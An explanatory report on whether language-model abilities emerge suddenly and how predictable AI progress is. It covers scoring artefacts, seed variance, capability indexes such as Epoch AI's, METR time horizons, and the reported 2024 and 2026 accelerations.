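Some abilities do appear suddenly, at least in small models that researchers can train many times. But scoring rules produced many of the jumps that researchers reported in 2022, and an exam with hundreds of varied questions smooths out most of the real jumps.

People who argue about whether abilities appear suddenly often mix up three questions: whether the model changes suddenly internally, whether its score changes suddenly, and whether anyone could have predicted either change. The answers can differ, because a sudden change can still be predictable. Water, for example, starts to boil suddenly, but we can predict when by measuring its temperature.

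### The case for sudden change

The dispute began in 2022, before GPT-4. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, while particular skills can appear without warning. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

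DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a specific ability to forecasting one day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a whole season's, and predicting a model's overall loss to the seasonal forecast. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, so a model can learn to add with almost no effect on its loss.

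Both examples have large gaps between model sizes, which could make a gradual rise look steep. In a third example, with a smaller gap, Google's models for writing programs barely improved while growing a hundredfold. The share of their programs that worked then rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. The paper listed dozens of examples, including MMLU.

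Their best evidence of unpredictability is a test called Word in Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. OpenAI's researchers, who knew GPT-3 best, saw this flat trend and doubted that more scale would help. They suggested that the network's design might be the problem and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the training compute.

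Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better despite being smaller and using less training compute. Better training data may be the reason.

### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues also recognized that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks, as small models increased in size, they assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance.

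Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this into a general explanation. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. If an answer counts only when every token is right, its score is that chance raised to the power of the number of tokens, which makes the curve much steeper. If we assume that GPT-3's sums have three-digit answers and that errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller models no longer look incapable of adding.

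Multiple-choice questions can also produce a jump, because a model gets full credit as soon as it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose four successively larger models give the right one of two options a probability of 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. The first two score 0 and the other two score 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves steadily from 0.31 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. On a long test, though, the total jumps only if the probabilities of the right answers to many questions pass 50% at about the same model size.

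Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways:

- They gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem. Accuracy jumped on long answers, but when they counted how many tokens were wrong in the same answers, the improvement was smooth.
- They added more test questions, and found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance.
- They looked at a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.
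- They created a jump on purpose. Small networks that reconstruct images improved gradually, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when only reconstructions below a chosen error counted.

The image experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. The other evidence is less conclusive. The largest GPT-3 model was 26 times the size of the next largest one tested, so ability could really have jumped somewhere between those sizes. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scoring rules. If most tasks use them, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had explained some of the reported emergent abilities but had not ruled out that models can have them.

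A smoother measure also doesn't help someone who needs the whole answer to be right, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. To predict exam scores, forecasters have to convert the smooth measure back into marks, and Wei and colleagues could not tell from the probabilities when scores would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

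### A threshold that remains under smoother scoring

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of English and Chinese text. When they plotted test scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

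In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son and colleagues found a similar pattern on their Korean reasoning test. Scores rose sharply between a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion that had trained on three times as much text. Size alone would have put those two in the wrong order. But the 19 models on their chart came from different developers and differed in training data and methods, so the chart is weak evidence of a threshold in compute.

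Du and colleagues used 12 tests. On eight of them, including the common-sense test HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, the similar Chinese test C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the math test GSM-8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability models gave the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that improvement is misleading because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues added up the squared errors for all four options, so a model that is certain of a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. None of their models beat 0.75 before the threshold.

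This is a good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues on the two multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't settle the question for GSM-8K, where the team scored only final answers and errors could have accumulated over several steps.

The scores also stayed flat and then rose gradually, rather than jumping. For someone who has only seen models with flat scores, the start of a gradual rise is as hard to foresee as a jump. Once the rise has begun, forecasters can extend the trend. The loss value of 2.2 can't be applied to OpenAI's models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

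An average score can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, so the average barely moved. Then they got worse at the easy questions while recovering on the hard ones. The average rose sharply when they started improving on the easy questions again.

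### Training the same model many times

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so a curve of scores against size partly reflects luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much luck matters by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

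In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, depending on whether the run had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped from failure to success at one size. Someone who trained one network per size could have seen either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

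The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring rule did not create them. One abrupt change even across all the seeds was the appearance of highly successful runs at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A failure at a given size can therefore mean that the network is too small to learn the skill, or just that this run didn't learn it.

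Training a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so for MMLU the team instead took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last part of each network to random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU practice questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result on MMLU |
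|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | All runs at about 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All runs at about 25% or more |

A score near 0% on a four-option test is worse than guessing and means the model did not give its answer in the required form. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions at all, and provides little evidence about how it learns law or medicine. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because scores on another of their tests, RACE, which uses a similar format, improved from the start.

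The clearest split came from a grammar task, in which Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two different rules. For "The dog that can swim does bark," the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?", while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" In one set of 80 runs, most models scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules give different questions, and some scored 0%.

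This is a problem for a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once. Suppose a skill has a 20% chance of being learned at one size and an 80% chance at the next, and the developer trains one model of each size. There is a 64% chance that only the larger model will learn the skill, which will then seem to have emerged. There is also a 16% chance that both models will learn it, a 16% chance that neither will, and a 4% chance that only the smaller one will. The developer would probably explain each of these results differently, although the odds behind them are the same.

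You couldn't tell from the loss which of these had happened. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss varied only a little between runs and fell into a single group, even when MMLU scores fell into two. A forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly could still give only the probability that a model would have a particular skill.

It isn't clear how much luck of this kind affects a model like GPT-4. In the MMLU experiment, the split disappeared with a larger model or more practice questions. Luck probably matters most for skills a model is only just able to learn, and much less for those that appear often in its training data.

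### Sudden changes that researchers can predict

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements within a single training run, using a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. The model's overall loss curve was smooth for most of the training. They divided the loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters were moving, and found groups of examples that improved suddenly together, including sums that require carrying a digit. Many sudden improvements at different times had added up to a smooth curve.

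*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model trained on Shakespeare switched from fragments to whole words and the switch was not visible in its loss curve. This adds little to the evidence because it is a single, tiny model.

The best-understood sudden change is the formation of induction heads. These are parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated passage. They form abruptly during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the timing depends on the training setup, including how much text the model processes between updates, but not on the model's size.

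In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) checked five public Pythia models that share the same settings. All five gained the ability by about 2.1 billion tokens of training. The previous saved versions were from about 1.1 billion tokens, so the exact times could still differ.

Howe then trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue repeated text. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed first. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training, while the best warning based on loss came only 50 steps ahead.

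Howe settled on the prediction rule before testing it on 20 new runs with two different setups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. The rule was less robust than this suggests. Halving the size of each update more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability's appearance. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, the rule also gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the ability could not form, and Howe had to add a second signal to correct this.

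These results separate the three questions:

| Case | Sudden inside the model? | Sudden in the score? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in GPT-3 (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Not tested | Only with all-or-nothing scoring | Perhaps, from the share of tokens right |
| MMLU (Du and colleagues) | Not tested | No, but flat until a threshold | Not by extending the flat part |
| 40-digit addition (Zhao and colleagues) | Not tested directly, but most runs either learned it or did not | Depends on the seed | Only the odds |
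| Repeated text (Howe) | Yes | Yes | Yes, shortly before |

Howe's method works only if someone knows which ability to watch for and what develops before it. No such early sign seems to be known for an ability as broad as legal reasoning. The method also gives its warning during training, which helps the developer but not outsiders, and it doesn't predict what a model ten times larger will do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot yet say whether new methods will make emergent abilities easier to forecast, and they disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are.

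### What this means for exams

An exam tests many skills, so the total score can rise gradually even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, each needing a different skill, and the chance of learning each skill rises from 20% to 80% between two model sizes. If the skills are independent, the smaller model will almost always score between 12% and 28%, and the larger one between 72% and 88%. Luck affects which questions each model gets right but has little effect on its total. Across sizes in between, the total would rise smoothly with the chance of learning each skill.

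The total score can still jump if most questions depend on the same skill, such as giving an answer in the required format. This may have happened among the older models that Katz and colleagues tested on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, since the weakest scored far below chance.

GPT-3.5 already did much better than guessing on both the bar exam and MMLU, so GPT-4's higher scores on those tests were not emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues used. A forecaster in late 2022 already had a trend to extend, but it was hard to know how far along it the next model would be.

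The jump in competitive programming with o1 was closer to a real surprise. But o1 was trained in a new way, and research on emergence mostly compares models that differ only in size or amount of training, so even a reliable theory of how abilities appear with scale might not have predicted the jump.

Total exam scores can also rise smoothly even when a single skill appears suddenly. Suppose a new model always correctly applies a rule of evidence that the previous model always missed. If the rule came up in four of the bar exam's 200 multiple-choice questions, this improvement would raise the multiple-choice score by only two percentage points.

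## Is progress smooth when many tests are combined?

Progress looks much smoother on a scale that combines dozens of tests than on the bar exam. On one such scale, GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5 by slightly less than a year of progress at the pace of that time. The best score then barely moved for a year. Since 2024 it has risen about twice as fast as before. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models were not about to stop improving.

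### How a capability index works

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A single test can't compare all the models, because one hard enough for GPT-5 would give GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same score of zero. But some of the same models took different tests. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's two results make it possible to compare A with C.

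The index rests on one formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. The log-odds on each test rise by α for each unit of capability.

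A program starts by giving every model the same capability and every test the same difficulty, then adjusts all the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, the test about what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

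This makes WinoGrande easy to work out by hand. GPT-4's capability is 1.60, so its predicted score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−1 × (1.60 − 0))) = 1 / (1 + 0.20) = 83%

OpenAI reported 87.5%, so the prediction is about four points too low. The formula also ignores guessing. WinoGrande's questions have two options, so a model with a capability of 0 would score about 50% by guessing.

The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but use it for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on a test of fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. The assumption still works fairly well. On tests with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models.

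The formula doesn't use dates or training compute, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, it isn't because someone chose the scale afterward to produce that line. The choice of tests still affects the result. For example, splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight.

### The GPT models on one scale

Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a more convenient scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale equals about 24 points on this one. The last column shows Epoch AI's values from September 2026.

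| Model | Release | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 126.2 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 1.40 | 119.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.67 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 147.1 |
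| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | 158.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 162.5 |

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.14 units above o3, which had reached 2.51 16 weeks earlier. The trend would have added 0.17 in that time. Someone who followed only the numbered GPT models might have seen a jump, because GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, a year's progress in just over five months.

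GPT-3.5 is too old for the regular index. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for a separate analysis, which put GPT-3.5 at 118.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8. The best score was rising by about 8.3 points a year in that period, so the 7.2-point gap equals about 10 months of progress.

Whether the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 counts as a jump depends on which date is used for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI dates it to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, which makes the gain slightly smaller than the trend would give. If ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is used instead, the gain is three times as large as the trend would give. The comparison is also partly circular, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are two of the few points that determine the early trend.

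These early values are rough. Epoch AI gives ranges of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4, and warns against relying on exact values before 2023. Different versions of the same model also get different values. In the September 2026 data, the June 2023 update of GPT-4 is four points below the original, and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later variant of GPT-3.5, range from 113 to 118. Measured from those three versions, GPT-4's gain would be 8 to 13 points, or 12 to 19 months of progress.

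Less than a year's progress, or even a year and a half's, looked so dramatic on the bar exam in large part because of the exam's steep slope. Epoch AI notes that on a test with a steep curve, a small rise in the index produces a large rise in the score. The 7.2 points are about 0.3 of Ho and colleagues' units. The log-odds on the bar exam's multiple-choice half rose by 1.2, which would imply a slope of about 4, compared with 1 for WinoGrande. The narrow spread of candidates' scores then magnified the gain in percentile.

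### GPT-4's year at the top

In the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, no model in the extended index scored higher than GPT-3.5. The closest rival was Google's PaLM, at 114.6. A chart of the best score by any developer therefore goes straight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

GPT-4 then led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so GPT-4's time in the lead may have been a few months longer or shorter.

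This looks like a step followed by a flat stretch. Epoch AI's straight line for models without reasoning training passes through about 123 in March 2023 and 129 in February 2024. GPT-4 was three points above the line and Claude 3 Opus nearly three below it, so the best available model went from half a year ahead of schedule to about five months behind. GPT-4 was still well inside the range of 116 to 131 that Epoch AI's method gives for a new record at that date. A forecaster with this line would have been a little surprised by GPT-4, and no more than that. (Nobody could have drawn the line in 2023, since GPT-4 is its first point.)

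The flat stretch also hides a good deal of progress by other developers, who were reaching scores that OpenAI had already reached. Anthropic's best score, for example, rose by seven points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus.

Since then, new records have come more often and by smaller margins. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The first reasoning models made two large gains in late 2024, when o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points and o1 beat o1-mini by 6.0. From the start of 2025 to August 2026, no new record in Epoch AI's data beat the old one by more than 3.2 points.

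### The speed-up in 2024

Unlike a step, a change of slope makes an old forecast's error grow over time. After a single step of five points, the forecast stays five points too low. If progress becomes six points a year faster, the forecast is about five points too low after 10 months and 18 points too low after three years.

Several analyses have found such a change in 2024.

| Analysis | Earlier rate | Later rate | When the rate changed |
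|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to August 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024, set in advance |

The last analysis fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning training, instead of searching for a date when the rate changed. The reasoning models start with o1-mini and o1-preview. The analysis has a lower earlier rate partly because it leaves out models before GPT-4, and therefore the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

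The April date counts against the theory that reasoning models caused the speed-up, since the first of them came out in September. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before their release. But the method behind that date requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's two separate lines are nearly five points apart in September 2024 and would cross in about February if extended backward. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope, a method that allows only a bend would put the bend too early, roughly where these analyses found it.

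Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that possibility more directly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score), the best predictions came from a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

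The fourth measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change reliably.

I would put more weight on the prediction test than on the break dates.

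Ho and colleagues ran their break-finding method on simulated data that contained no speed-up, and it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average. The speed-up they found in the real data was 1.95 times, just below their threshold of two. The analyses share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The measures that sped up tend to be in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

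### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the other long-running measure. METR had people complete a set of tasks, recorded how long they took and gave the same tasks to models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe the original set as 170 tasks, ranging from small pieces of software work to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. The formula has the same shape as the one behind the index:

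chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. These are METR's results for OpenAI's models, collected by Epoch AI.

| Model | Time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
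| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 14 to 59 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 to 18 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| o3 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 67 to 271 minutes |

The jump to GPT-4 is easier to see in the horizon than on the index. If GPT-3.5 is dated to March 2022, the horizon doubled about every 11 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and about every four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was behind METR's original long-term estimate of a doubling every seven months, but GPT-4 caught up, so the doubling time over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was close to that estimate, at six and a half months.

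OpenAI's models show another flat stretch and then another jump, from 9 minutes for the last GPT-4o to 39 minutes for o1 a month later. Anthropic's models fill most of that gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024, and its October update reached 30.

Models that score higher on the index usually have longer horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula gives horizons of just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both of which are roughly right.

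Growth in time horizons also sped up. Epoch AI dated the change to October 2024, six months later than on the index, and estimated the speedup at about 40%. A later revision by METR showed a larger speedup. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, the horizon for recent models doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold each year.

### A predicted plateau

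In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the same data fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Such a curve steepens until its inflection point and then levels off, and they found that this point had passed on June 6, 2025.

Their fuller model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one curve flattens, the other can keep the total rising, so separate advances can look like a single exponential. They put the inflection points at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough, growth would then level off. They presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's view, not as a refutation of it.

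The simpler curve failed almost immediately. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's best results around June 2025 were 90 to 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes, though the range ran from under 2 hours to 20 hours. Todd gives a horizon of about 14 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

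The curve went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of minutes. Measured in minutes, an error of 30 minutes counts equally for every model, so the few most recent models largely determined the curve.

The fuller model is harder to test because its forecast only differs from METR's after about July 3, 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, almost exactly on the trend line, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. This is weak support for the fuller model at best, because o1 led for longer than that in the middle of a period of fast progress.

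Later evidence is much less favorable to a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were weaker at work that required judgment. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI and considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A measure built from tasks with checkable answers would not show a plateau in that kind of work.

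### Signs of a second speed-up in 2026

METR also spent 11 weeks studying progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after the 2024 speed-up, so this would be a second speed-up.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says the difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do.

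Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

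The data could also contain a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Claude Mythos is a larger type of model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The redrawn trend also fits the points well. The two readings imply different forecasts, because a jump from building a larger model happens once, while a steeper slope continues.

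Todd had found that spring that Mythos was about on trend on Epoch AI's index, but represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. His best guess was that the indexes differed because Anthropic's contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He thought the most likely explanation for the faster progress was chance or an unusually large training run. METR's later finding about compute is evidence against a large training run as the explanation, at least for the whole period.

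The sharpest break is the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pre-training loss. Ge and colleagues were right that base models had been improving slowly, since loss had barely moved for years, but they did not expect progress to speed up again. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the steep fall in loss is catching up, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

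Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own, the MCI, shows a matching break from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from December 5 that tries to explain why. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss would not reflect this, because it covers only one token at a time.

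The index had already risen without a matching fall in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is about three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

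## Can a model's exam scores be predicted from smaller models?

Developers can predict a model's loss from models trained with thousands of times less compute, but test scores are harder to predict. Forecasts for common tests are typically off by a few percentage points when the larger model uses the same training method and only a few times more compute, and they can be useless when the method changes. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and part of its result on a programming test, but it published no advance forecast for any exam.

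### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss with this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly.

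Suppose c is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above c by a fifth. Three small models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, might have losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. These three points are just enough to work out the three constants, and the formula then gives losses of 1.01 and 0.91 for the next two tenfold increases.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the formula to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and used no partial results from GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the prediction was very accurate and showed the match on a chart.

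OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. The formula was:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary score does. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary score is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. Correctly forecasting this average is therefore not quite the same as forecasting GPT-4's ordinary score, which OpenAI reported as 67%.

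OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult to estimate and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

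This was a real forecast from much smaller models, but leaving out the hardest problems made it easier. A larger model's first successes on those problems would look most like a new ability, and the dispute over emergence is about such apparent new abilities.

The report includes no advance forecasts of its exam results. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models. Forecasting GPT-4's bar exam score from much smaller models would have been difficult. Epoch AI estimates that compute increased a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, so a model with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute had about a tenth of GPT-3's. GPT-3 scored only nine points above chance on the multiple-choice half of the exam, so the smaller models would probably have scored at about chance.

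OpenAI also described a task on which extending the trend from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a drop in accuracy for GPT-4. The task, Hindsight Neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, whatever the outcome. For example, paying $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 is a good decision even for someone who loses. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

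### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters predict test scores in two stages. They first predict loss from compute, as OpenAI did, and then predict the score from the loss, using models that already exist. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, with the probability of the right answer in place of general loss. A common formula for getting from loss to score is an S-shaped curve:

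score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a + b is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b. The constant k is negative because a lower loss gives a higher score.

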